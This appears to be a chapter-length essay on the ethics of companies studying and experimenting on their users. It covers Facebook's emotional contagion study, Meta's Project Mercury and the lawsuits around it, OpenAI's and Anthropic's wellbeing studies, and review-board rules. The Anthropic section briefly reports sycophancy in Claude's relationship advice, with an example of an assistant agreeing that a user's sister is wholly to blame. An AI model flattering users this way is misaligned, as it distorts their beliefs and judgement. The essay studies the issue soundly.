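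In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People accept an experiment that pays some employees €5 to go, but not one that fines some employees for staying away, because they dislike the fine. Simonsohn likewise thinks Facebook's mistake was to fill people's feeds with sadder posts, and that users would have minded even more if it had done so to everyone.

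Part of the disagreement is statistical. Suppose 20 per cent of people object to policy A, a different 20 per cent object to policy B, and nobody objects to experiments themselves. A test that includes both policies will still offend 40 per cent. Meyer and colleagues had compared the test with the average rating of each policy, so some of the apparent aversion could have arisen this way. In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, comparing the test with the policy each person would have liked least. The test scored 3.48 on average and the least-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

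However, each person in the original studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to pair up ratings from different people, using a correlation of 0.33 that they estimated from 99 new participants. They did not reanalyse the scenarios about the hospital and a doctor comparing two drugs, which they thought had other flaws. For example, the hospital director in the test knows of two ways to save lives and, for no stated reason, gives each patient only one.

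In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each of 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test comparing them, so there was no need to pair ratings from different people. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test below their own least-liked policy. In the hospital scenario, the test scored 3.33 and the least-liked policy 3.63. In the fifth scenario, about self-driving cars, the test scored higher than the least-liked policy. Across the five scenarios, 24 per cent of people objected to the test but to neither policy.

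This is good evidence that some people dislike experiments as such. But the reaction is not universal, since 37 per cent of participants ranked the test as the best of the three options.

Later studies suggest that aversion to experiments also depends on how researchers ask about it. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis ran seven studies of medical scenarios, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. They found aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six versions with changes such as different wording, more ways to respond and participants from other countries. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that these versions changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of the measures did show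 aversion.

Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, compared people's moral judgements about a policy experiment with the choices people made when real households could be affected. They used a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When they asked people which option was morally most appropriate, 39 per cent chose a randomised test of two ways to encourage households to take part. When they told 500 other people that their choice might determine what happened to 200 actual households, 72 per cent chose the test, as did 67 per cent of 75 policymakers and practitioners.

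People had to pick one option and could have considered all of them acceptable, so those outside the 39 per cent did not necessarily disapprove of the test. The 72 per cent may also be high because some participants could later earn money by predicting the results, although raising the chance of this from 10 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. These people were also choosing for other households, which is easier than agreeing to be in an experiment themselves.

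Most of this research has little bearing on Facebook's experiment. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of policies that people found about equally appropriate, and the German households risked nothing worse than a letter or a reminder inside the refrigerator. Surveys of attitudes also cannot establish whether a test is ethical. If people are prejudiced against experiments, an outcry is weak evidence that a company did something wrong, but the company might still have wronged the people in the test.

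### When one version is meant to be worse

Meyer's defence depends on the company being entitled to give either version to everyone. The dating site OkCupid did not meet this condition when it told some users that they were better matches than it had calculated, to see whether the suggestion alone would make them get on. Lying to every customer about their matches would be wrong, so the argument can't justify lying to a random few.

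The defence works only partly for Facebook. The company might plausibly have offered everyone a feed with fewer negative posts, but not one missing up to 90 per cent of friends' cheerful posts. Nothing in the paper suggests that Facebook was considering such a feed, and without the experiment the users who received it would have had their ordinary feeds.

Meyer's side can answer that nobody knew the gloomier feed was worse. Some researchers had suggested that seeing friends' happiness online makes people feel inferior, in which case hiding cheerful posts would have helped. The uncertainty was real, and Kramer and colleagues present their results as evidence against that theory. But they predicted that people who saw fewer positive posts would write less positively. Researchers who expect to make people gloomier, even slightly, have a reason to ask their permission first, even though the prediction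 may be wrong.

Companies can also argue that a bad practice does less damage in a test than in a launch. Suppose a social network is about to make everyone's profile public by default, and tests this first on 1 per cent of its users. If public profiles help stalkers find people, the test will harm about a hundredth as many people as the launch would. The test is clearly better than the launch, but the company could also leave the profiles private, or make public only the profiles of people who agree. An argument that compares a test only with imposing one version or the other on everyone leaves out these options.

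This limits how much the defence helps someone who wants to measure a privacy harm. To find out how much damage public profiles do, a researcher has to compare them with private ones, and expects the people with public profiles to be worse off. The defence is more useful for a withdrawal experiment, in which the profiles are already public and the company makes a random group of them private.

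## Companies' internal studies of their users' wellbeing

A company that removes an exposure for some of its users may learn that it has been harming the rest. School districts suing Meta say that this happened at Facebook in 2020 and that the company did not disclose the result.

### Project Mercury

In Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook. The study became public in November 2025 through a filing by the school districts' lawyers. According to Insurance Journal, the filing quotes internal documents in which Meta staff wrote that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

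The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work and said that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. It quotes one staff researcher who said the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another who worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. It also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

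Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study, Mercury, because its method was flawed. According to LegalReader, Stone said that Mercury was a pilot for more complex research and had tried and failed to overcome the effect of participants' expectations. In his account, it showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

The two sides agree that the study took place, that people who left reported feeling better, and that Meta ended it. The claims about why Meta ended it and that Meta misled Congress are allegations. The documents behind the filing were not public when it appeared, and Stone said the lawyers had cherry-picked quotations.

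Meta's scientific point is reasonable, since the independent deactivation trials have the same weakness. But the researchers who ran those trials published their results and explained the weakness. Meta could also have asked people beforehand what they expected from leaving, and checked whether those who expected no change felt better too.

In Meta's favour, it worked with Allcott and colleagues in the same year on their much larger deactivation trial. But those results appeared only in 2025, and Meta could have published the Mercury results, with their caveats, in the meantime.

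The answer to Congress may have been literally true, because testing the effects of a week away from Facebook does not show how Instagram affects teenage girls. It would still have been misleading if it left legislators thinking the company had no experimental evidence on its users' mental health.

### What the Instagram research showed

Meta, then called Facebook, had faced a similar accusation in September 2021. The Wall Street Journal published internal research on Instagram that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before leaving the company. Researchers had written on the best-known slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

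That figure came from a survey and covered only girls who said they had recently had problems with body image. Of these, 32 per cent said Instagram made the problem worse, 22 per cent said it made it better, and 46 per cent said it made no difference. If half of all girls had such problems, the 32 per cent would be about one in six of all girls. Facebook also pointed out that on 11 of the 12 subjects in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

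Neither set of answers can show what effect Instagram had, for the same reason as in the health app example. Surveys are better evidence when the harm is an event on the platform. Arturo Béjar, a former head of child safety at the company, told a Senate committee in 2023 that 13 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances there within a single week. Researchers do not need a control group to know that these advances happened on Instagram, but they would need one to know how many the same children would have received elsewhere.

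The leaked documents also described an experiment called Project Daisy, in which Instagram hid the number of likes on posts because teenagers had told researchers that the number made them anxious. Staff reported to Mark Zuckerberg in 2020 that overall measures of wellbeing had not changed, which anyone who had read only the surveys would probably not have expected. The teenagers may still have been right, because likes could cause some anxiety without affecting a general measure. Daisy also tested only one feature of Instagram.

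### What lawyers used the research for

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health. Her lawyers had shown the jury Project Myst, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta ran with the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. Parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling, so the survey is weak evidence that supervision doesn't work, but it is much better evidence that Meta had a reason to doubt its own advice to parents.

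New Mexico's case over harm to children relied partly on accounts that state investigators had opened in the names of invented children. The investigators recorded what happened to the accounts, much as the FTC did with its invented consumers. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the $567 million payment in August, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

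Later that month Meta settled with the states that had sued it in federal court. The states had alleged that Meta designed its apps to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them from the public (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). They also accused it of collecting data about children under 13, a claim that does not require measuring harm. EPIC says the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents.

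In a lawsuit against a company, its internal research can help to show that a product harmed people, or it can show that the company had received a warning. A survey in which teenagers blame Instagram for their anxiety is good evidence of a warning, even though it is poor evidence that Instagram caused the anxiety. If the company is accused of misleading the public, the warning may be enough, so a study that would not convince a scientist of the harm can still be part of why the company loses.

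The federal trial ended in its second week, so no jury decided what the research showed, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The school districts' claims continue. Meta settled the first, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, before trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* quotes lawyers who say 1,200 districts remain.

### Does the settlement require any research?

Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, as well as territories and the District of Columbia (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). About $12 billion is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Meta must limit teenagers' use at night, cap their daily use, hide like counts by default, and offer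 a chronological, non-personalised feed. Meta's own experiment had found no general benefit from hiding likes, which is a reason to check whether the new rules work.

The settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. The auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. But the auditor's job is to assess whether Meta has carried out the agreement, so Meta could pass by introducing every feature on time, even if the features made no difference to how the teenagers who use them feel.

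The public will see little of what the auditor finds. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, point out that Meta can leave anything it considers "nonpublic, proprietary, or Confidential" out of the published summaries, and that the auditor's role may end after five years. They find this worrying because the case was partly about concealed data. The California Attorney General notes that a court order will also forbid Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. The order should discourage false reassurance, but Meta can comply with it by saying nothing about those features.

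Meta has also promised research by outsiders. In a statement quoted by IAPP, the company said the settlement will establish an independent foundation, with which Meta will share data from users who consent. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack could find no such obligation in the settlement. If they are right, the states could not make Meta fund the foundation or give it data.

The chronological feed would make a good experiment at very little ethical cost. Teenagers who choose it will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Meta could instead show a reminder that the option exists to a random half of teenagers. Suppose 5 per cent of those without the reminder use the chronological feed, compared with 25 per cent of those with it, and average mood is 0.01 standard deviations better in the reminded half. If the reminder affects mood only by getting people to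 switch, then:

effect on those who switch = 0.01 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.05 standard deviations

Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000 people per group, as it did in the emotional contagion study, and Meta has far more teenage users than that. The experiment would expose nobody to anything new. It would also come closer than any deactivation trial to isolating a privacy harm, because the two feeds differ mainly in whether Meta uses what it knows about the reader. The order of the posts also changes, so the comparison is imperfect. Asking teenagers about their moods would require their consent and their parents'.

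### What a company owes once it has looked

A company that has evidence of harm must at least not deny having it. Whether it must publish every worrying result is less obvious, because some will be false alarms. Suppose a company tests 100 features, of which 10 are harmful. Its tests detect 80 per cent of the harmful ones, and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others:

correct alarms = 10 × 0.80 = 8

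false alarms = 90 × 0.05 = 4.5

More than a third of the alarms would be false, so a company could fairly say that publishing each one immediately would frighten people needlessly. But this argument supports repeating the tests that found harm, and the school districts accuse Meta of doing the opposite. It also doesn't justify publishing only the reassuring results, since those would include results for two of the harmful features.

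How much a company should do about an uncertain result depends on how disruptive the remedy would be. Turning off notifications at night is a small change that is easy to reverse, so even weak evidence could justify it. Closing a service that people use to keep in touch with their families would require far better evidence. Between these extremes, a company can tell users about the finding and offer them a way to reduce their exposure while it runs another study.

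People who take part in a study have an additional claim to have its results disclosed. The possible benefit to others is what justifies asking them to give their time and private information, and perhaps to endure some distress. If the company hides the results, they have borne that burden without benefiting anyone outside the company. A consent form that promised a contribution to science would then have been misleading, even if it described the procedure accurately.

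The law sometimes requires companies to disclose risks their products pose. In the United States, a company that learns of a substantial hazard in a physical product, such as a cot or a heater, must normally tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. No general federal rule requires a similar report from a social network that learns it is making people depressed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to their users' mental wellbeing every year and to publish reports, from which they may remove confidential information.

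### The incentive not to look

If internal research can cost a company billions of dollars, its lawyers may advise it to stop doing the research. This is a serious argument against making companies pay more for harms they knew about.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a feature harms its users, and that any harm would total $100 million. Removing the feature would cost the company $60 million, so if it is harmful, it should go. If the company never studies it, injured users have a 40 per cent chance of winning $100 million in court. If the company finds harm and carries on, the study raises their chance to 80 per cent, and punitive damages raise the award to $300 million. The company's expected costs are:

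never looking = 0.5 × 0.4 × $100m = $20m

looking, and removing the feature if it is harmful = 0.5 × $60m = $30m

looking, and carrying on regardless = 0.5 × 0.8 × $300m = $120m

The cheapest choice is never to look. The table shows how different legal rules would change the expected costs, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Never look | Look and remove | Look and carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for known harm only | 20 | 30 | 120 |
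| No punitive damages | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Courts may not see internal studies | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Punitive damages for untested harm too | 60 | 30 | 120 |

Abolishing punitive damages doesn't help, because a study still makes the users' case easier to prove. Keeping studies out of court removes the penalty for doing them, but the company then has no reason to act on what it finds. The last rule is the only one under which a company pays least by studying its users and removing a harmful feature. So the argument could be right about companies' incentives without showing that courts should go easier on companies that knew, since courts could instead be harder on companies that chose not to know.

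Under American product law, courts can already hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, which includes what reasonable testing would have revealed. But it is hard to show what a test would have found when nobody ran it. Facebook's users could not have proved in 2020 what Project Mercury would find, and outside researchers can seldom run a holdout on a company's product.

The example leaves out some reasons for a company to look for harm. It may want to keep its users happy, or its staff may insist on a study. It can also avoid much of the liability for misleading people by publishing what it finds. But a company that removes a harmful feature may still have to compensate people for past harm, and its own study would help them sue. This makes looking for harm less attractive than the table suggests.

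There is some evidence that companies respond to this incentive. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that, after Haugen's disclosures, Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, and that its lawyers had screened or blocked work on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business. The following month Yvonne Williams, a judge in the District of Columbia, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not keep those exchanges secret as legal advice. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had destroyed any findings.

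This supports the claim that fear of lawsuits affects research, but it also shows a weakness in the proposed remedy. Meta already had some protection, since courts normally cannot see what lawyers tell their clients. If the judge is right, Meta used that protection to weaken the research rather than to do it candidly.

A better arrangement would protect research only if the company commits to publishing it before knowing the result. Meta has tried something close to this. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes more transparent research, describes a pilot in which Meta shares data with academics who study wellbeing. If researchers register their questions and methods beforehand, a company cannot easily stop a study because it dislikes the answer, but it can still decide which studies to allow.

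### OpenAI's trial and its grants for research on teenagers

AI companies have begun to study their users' wellbeing earlier in the life of their products, and have published some of their findings. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a trial in which 981 American adults agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice, or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters, or whatever they liked.

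In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it. News reports concentrated on this finding. However, the researchers assigned the type of conversation but let participants decide how long to talk, so the trial cannot show that heavier use caused these differences. Lonely people may have talked for longer.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can show whether a voice affects people differently from text, but not whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would be without it. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants, is better suited to that question.

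Even the comparison between voice and text could detect only fairly large effects. With about 327 people in each group, and before any adjustment for how lonely they were at the start, the formula from the fraud study gives:

δ = √(7.85 × 2 / 327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

That is more than twice the benefit of leaving Facebook for four weeks. Because participants had consented, OpenAI could have recruited many more without facing the objection to Facebook's emotional contagion study, but it would also have had to collect many more private conversations. The researchers used software to analyse over 300,000 messages, including messages from people they had told to talk about personal matters.

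On 8 September 2026, OpenAI opened applications for $5 million in grants for outside researchers to study teenagers, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post. Single awards can reach $1 million, and the studies can be experimental or observational. Proposals earn credit if they can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favour AI companies. OpenAI encourages researchers to publish but does not require it, and the panel that reviews applications includes its own staff.

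SmarterArticles complains that OpenAI does not require researchers to register studies in advance. It also complains that researchers who hear back by mid-November must send an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, which it thinks leaves time for surveys and interviews but not for following teenagers over years. The second complaint is too strong, since researchers can send an early update on a long project. The grant also does not require researchers to publish, which matters more. A university researcher will usually want to publish, but a requirement would protect an unwelcome result if either the researcher or OpenAI later preferred not to release it.

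The grants' evidence about cause will depend on which study designs OpenAI funds. Outside researchers can ask randomly chosen teenagers to take a break from ChatGPT, but only OpenAI can change the product. It missed an opportunity to test such changes when it began introducing ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. This version has quiet hours and notifies parents about high-risk conversations, and OpenAI expected most of the rollout to take about two weeks. If it had instead given teenagers the less urgent features, such as quiet hours, in random order over several months, it could have compared those who already had them with those still waiting. Deliberately delaying the notifications would be much harder to defend, because a parent who receives one might prevent a suicide.

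Consent is also harder with teenagers. A parent's permission protects a child from agreeing to something unwise, but a teenager who talks to ChatGPT about being gay, or about violence at home, may not want a parent to know those conversations exist. Requiring parental permission could therefore leave out the teenagers with the most to lose from exposure, while waiving it would mean relying on a 13-year-old's judgement about a record that could last for decades.

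### Anthropic's conversations and surveys

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has studied its users in two different ways. In one study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations without asking users how they felt. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that talking to Claude would lead people to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. One example is a user who sends a partner a confrontational message exactly as Claude drafted it, and later regrets it.

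Anthropic reports that the potential for severe disempowerment appeared in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the kind. In a sample of 1.5 million, that is between 150 and 1,500 conversations. When something is this rare, the count depends heavily on how often the software that classifies conversations raises a false alarm. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the severe cases, these make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, and it wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

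correct flags = 1,500 × 0.9 = 1,350

false flags = 1,498,500 × 0.001 ≈ 1,500

More than half of the flagged conversations would then be false alarms, even though the software was right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The study had no control group and did not measure what happened to people afterwards. It found risky conversations, which on Calo's view are not yet harms. Users' ratings don't show whether people were harmed either, because those affected at first rated these conversations positively, according to The Decoder. Someone who wants to hear that their sister is entirely to blame for a quarrel will probably like an assistant that agrees.

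Anthropic did not ask these users to join a study. It defends the study by saying that its method preserves privacy, because software classifies the conversations and researchers work mainly with totals and summaries. This greatly reduces the chance that an employee will read about someone's divorce, but it is not consent, and some people would object to any analysis of what they had confided. The study did not change their conversations, though, so any complaint would be about being observed, and Anthropic already held the records. The data also include people who never used Claude, such as the sister in the quarrel.

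For its second study, Anthropic surveyed about 2,000 paid participants. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that how they approached AI was generally more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of their use.

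凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic study of people who used Claude for six months. Their life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships hardly changed over that time, but their sense of their own capability fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, agreement that they were building new skills and knowledge fell by 0.27 points, three times the fall in the whole sample. In interviews conducted by an AI, a quarter of that age group said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 45 and over.

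People who used Claude more did not lose more confidence, and those whose use increased felt slightly more capable. 凤凰网 concludes from the first finding that AI should not take the blame, but neither finding rules out harm. Someone who starts an ambitious project may use Claude more and also feel more capable because of the project, which would hide any damage to their skills. Ten minutes a day might also do as much harm as an hour, if a student would otherwise have worked out the answer in that time.

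The study also does not show that Claude caused the fall in capability. It had no control group, so a poor job market for young programmers could explain the fall just as well. Only 28 per cent of the original sample completed both surveys, and the sample did not include people who had already given up Claude because it made them feel stupid. The finding about how people approach AI could have another explanation too, because people whose lives are going well may find it easier to be deliberate about anything. That finding suits Anthropic, which earns more when people use Claude more, although the company also published the fall in capability.

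A randomised test could separate some of these explanations. Anthropic could recruit volunteers, give half of them a version of Claude that asks them to attempt a problem before it helps, and test six months later who can solve problems alone. This would measure skills instead of confidence, and people could agree to it without spoiling the result.

In another study, Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 to see what personal guidance people ask for, and used the work in training later models. In advice about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic, or too eager to agree, half as often as its predecessor. Many companies do less with their research, but this result measures a change in Claude's answers. It would take another study to find out whether Claude's users now have better relationships.

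Anthropic has also run analyses designed by researchers at Stanford and Oxford, each on about 250,000 Claude conversations. It says its legal and privacy staff approved the analyses first. Anthropic reports that early results suggest people are more positive in conversations where Claude is warm. This can't show that warmth improves anyone's mood, because cheerful people may prompt Claude to be warmer. The arrangement avoids copying users' conversations to several universities, but the outside researchers depend on Anthropic to run the analysis.

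### The cost of linking conversations to wellbeing

The studies that reveal the most about users' lives also collect the most sensitive records. Researchers can learn what people discuss with Claude from a million conversations without names, but not whether those people are unhappy. They can link each person's conversations to a questionnaire about loneliness to study how the two are related, but this creates a file that shows both how lonely someone is and what they discuss privately with Claude.

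Participants can consent to having their answers linked to their use of Claude, as people in a paid study can, but they may not realize how much the two reveal together. Someone might be willing to tell a researcher that they are depressed, and to let the company count their messages, without wanting anyone to know that they ask Claude every night about leaving their husband. A good consent form would ask about the linking separately and say whether it covers the content of conversations or only the time spent on them. Anthropic's finding about the amount of use requires only data on time spent.

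The company can also destroy the link between the two sets of records once it has the results, but a lawsuit can prevent this. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. The public learned about Project Mercury through discovery, and plaintiffs who say a chatbot harmed them will have good reason to demand a company's wellbeing studies too. If the company still has the linked records, lawyers on both sides could end up with participants' answers about their loneliness.

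## Who reviews experiments on users

In most of the company studies described so far, the company decided for itself whether the risk to its users was acceptable. A university researcher would usually have needed a review board's permission to run the same study. In the United States, whether anyone else must review an experiment depends mainly on who runs it, who pays for it and what it is for, and much less on the danger to the people in it.

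Suppose a social network shows people where their friends are on a map, and an experimenter wants to measure how much harm this does. The experimenter randomly assigns whether each user's friends see the user's exact position, only the neighbourhood, or only the city, and after three months compares how many users in each group report unwanted contact. Most users would come to no harm in any group, but someone who has left a violent partner and is still connected to the partner's cousin could be in serious danger if the cousin saw their exact position.

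### When the Common Rule applies

The Common Rule covers research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". People are human subjects under the rule if a researcher learns about them by interacting with them or changing their surroundings, or uses private information that identifies them. Varying what appears on a map changes people's surroundings, so users in the location experiment would be human subjects.

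A company's A/B test usually falls outside the rule because no federal agency pays for it. Even if one paid, a test done only to improve a product would not count as research. Michelle Meyer argues in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018) that Facebook could easily have kept the emotional contagion experiment outside the definition of research by writing it up differently or not publishing it.

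Studies of existing records can fall outside the rule too. Companies usually file data under a customer number. Under federal guidance, analysing such records is generally not human subjects research if the researchers have agreed never to see the key that links numbers to names. Withholding the key is poor protection for location data, because a few weeks of someone's movements will often reveal where they live and work.

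Nearly all universities review all their research on people, whoever pays for it, though the law doesn't require them to. Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, and James Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that this made Facebook's experiment illegal there. Regulators who commission experiments may face fewer requirements than universities. The FTC is not among the fifteen departments and agencies that Meyer's chapter lists as having adopted the federal rule, so FTC money alone would not have brought a privacy experiment under it.

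### When a board can waive consent

A board can waive consent if a study meets certain conditions. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* lists the four that applied before 2018. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must not be practicable without the waiver, and researchers must debrief participants where appropriate. The revised rule added a fifth condition, that a study using identifiable information must not be practicable without identifying people.

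The location experiment would probably fail the first condition if it showed friends more than they could see before. It might pass if everyone on the network already shared their exact position and the researcher only blurred the map for some of them. That would make it a withdrawal experiment. Suggesting such a change is one of the most useful things a board can do.

A waiver should also be hard to get if the researcher could have asked people earlier. Meyer suggests that companies ask customers for consent once, in separate research terms, and give them a short quiz to check that they understood. This would be much better than burying the word "research" in a data policy, but it would not satisfy the Common Rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), a one-time "broad consent" can replace the ordinary kind only for storing and reusing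 identifiable information or tissue, not for changing what people's friends can see.

The rule does allow something like Prolific's advance consent to deception. Researchers can skip most of the requirements for a brief, harmless intervention on adults who have agreed to it, and may mislead those who agreed beforehand to be misled. This exemption would not cover three months of sharing an exact location, which is not brief and could cause harm.

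### What review boards miss about information

The best argument for a review board is that its members have no stake in the experiment. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 researchers in a European group that studies how the internet works. One interviewee wanted somebody else to weigh the risks and benefits, because anyone interested in a topic will be biased towards studying it.

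Boards can also handle many ordinary data risks without technical expertise. They can ask who holds the key that links codes to names, and when the researchers will destroy it. Under the Common Rule, they must check that a study adequately protects privacy and confidentiality, and they can demand changes or refuse approval.

However, many of the researchers told Amin and colleagues that boards lacked the expertise to spot hidden risks and often approved projects they didn't fully understand. One researcher had scanned a million internet addresses that all turned out to depend on a single router. The scan overwhelmed the router, and nobody behind it could get online. A board used to reviewing questionnaires would be unlikely to foresee that. The interviews come from a single research group, and researchers have a reason to complain about boards that slow them down. But the US rule does allow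 boards to lack this expertise. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, but none of them has to know anything about data security. The board can invite experts, but they can't vote.

The rule also deals poorly with harms caused by the spread of information. It exempts research on identifiable information if the information is "publicly available". A researcher could argue that this exemption covers even the stolen Vastaamo therapy notes, since they appeared online.

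Review boards weigh the risks to subjects, but a leak can also endanger people who are not subjects. If a woman in the location experiment is living in a women's refuge, her position on the map also shows where the other residents are. Researchers must report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but they would do so only after the address had been revealed.

Review boards count the importance of what a study may discover as a benefit, but HHS instructs them not to count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge as a risk. If the location experiment showed a company how to get people to reveal more about themselves, the board could count the discovery as a benefit but could not count the company's later use of it as a risk. The rule limits the power of boards, which could otherwise block research for its political consequences. But it leaves nobody responsible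 for considering whether a study of manipulation will mainly help people who want to manipulate others.

Academic conferences provide a further check. Bhalerao and colleagues note that several security and privacy conferences now have ethics committees that examine submitted papers. These committees can discourage future unethical studies by refusing to publish one, but they see it only after people have already been subjected to the experiment.

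### Review inside the company

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), published a year before the emotional contagion paper, Calo proposed that companies review their own experiments. He made the proposal because companies need nobody's approval to run a study, even one meant to help them profit at their customers' expense.

Under the proposal, the FTC, the Commerce Department or industry would commission a statement of principles, as Congress did after Tuskegee. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would set up a small committee of employees with different training, such as lawyers and engineers. The committee would fast-track anything clearly meant to benefit customers. It would look more closely at other studies, such as one testing how long cinemagoers will sit through advertisements before demanding their money back.

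Calo called this a thought experiment and expected companies to try to game it. He hoped they would cooperate anyway, to avoid scandals and perhaps to earn some legal protection from the FTC. In 2015 the White House drafted a privacy bill with a related idea. FTC-approved boards could have let companies use data in unexpected ways without asking, if asking was impractical and the benefits to other people outweighed the privacy risks. Congress never passed the bill.

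Facebook set up its own process for reviewing research in October 2014, after the outcry over its emotional contagion study. Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, conceded in *Research at Facebook* that it should have considered non-experimental ways to do the research. From then on, studies of particular groups or deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, would get extra review, as would collaborations with academics.

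*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the company reviewed studies at the time. An employee proposed a study to a research lead, a specialist with training in ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine tests, such as changing the colour of a button, and sent sensitive studies to a group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. Those studies went ahead only if all five agreed that they had clear benefits and that the researchers had dealt with the risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* summarises a longer article by Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, which argues that academic guidelines don't always address what companies need to consider.

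Some sorting of this kind is unavoidable. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, or about 40 every working day. No committee could discuss them all, but if 2 per cent were sensitive, it would have about four a week to review. The weak point is that a research lead may wrongly consider a study routine, in which case it never reaches the five experts.

The location experiment could easily miss extra review at Facebook, which was triggered by the group or the subject being studied. A change to a map might not raise concern on either ground. The experiment would more likely go to the company's separate privacy review, whose staff might check that the company was allowed to use the data without asking whether a violent ex-partner could use it to find someone.

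Facebook's process also had more serious limits. The benefits the five experts weighed included benefits to Facebook. Jackman mentions no general requirement to ask users for consent and no publication of the group's decisions. The company can also change the process whenever it likes. An internal review can protect the company instead of its users. Meta's lawyers later screened studies because of what the research might reveal, which is nearly the opposite of what Calo intended.

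### The DETOUR Act

In 2014, Senator Mark Warner asked the FTC to investigate the emotional contagion experiment, according to Augusta Free Press' *Senators introduce bill to ban manipulative dark patterns*. He later sponsored several versions of a bill that would have required review of such experiments. The U.S. Senate's *DETOUR Act* (2023) would have required online services with more than 100 million users in any 30-day period to get each user's express consent before dividing people into groups for research designed to alter their emotions. Agreeing to the general terms of service would not have counted as consent.

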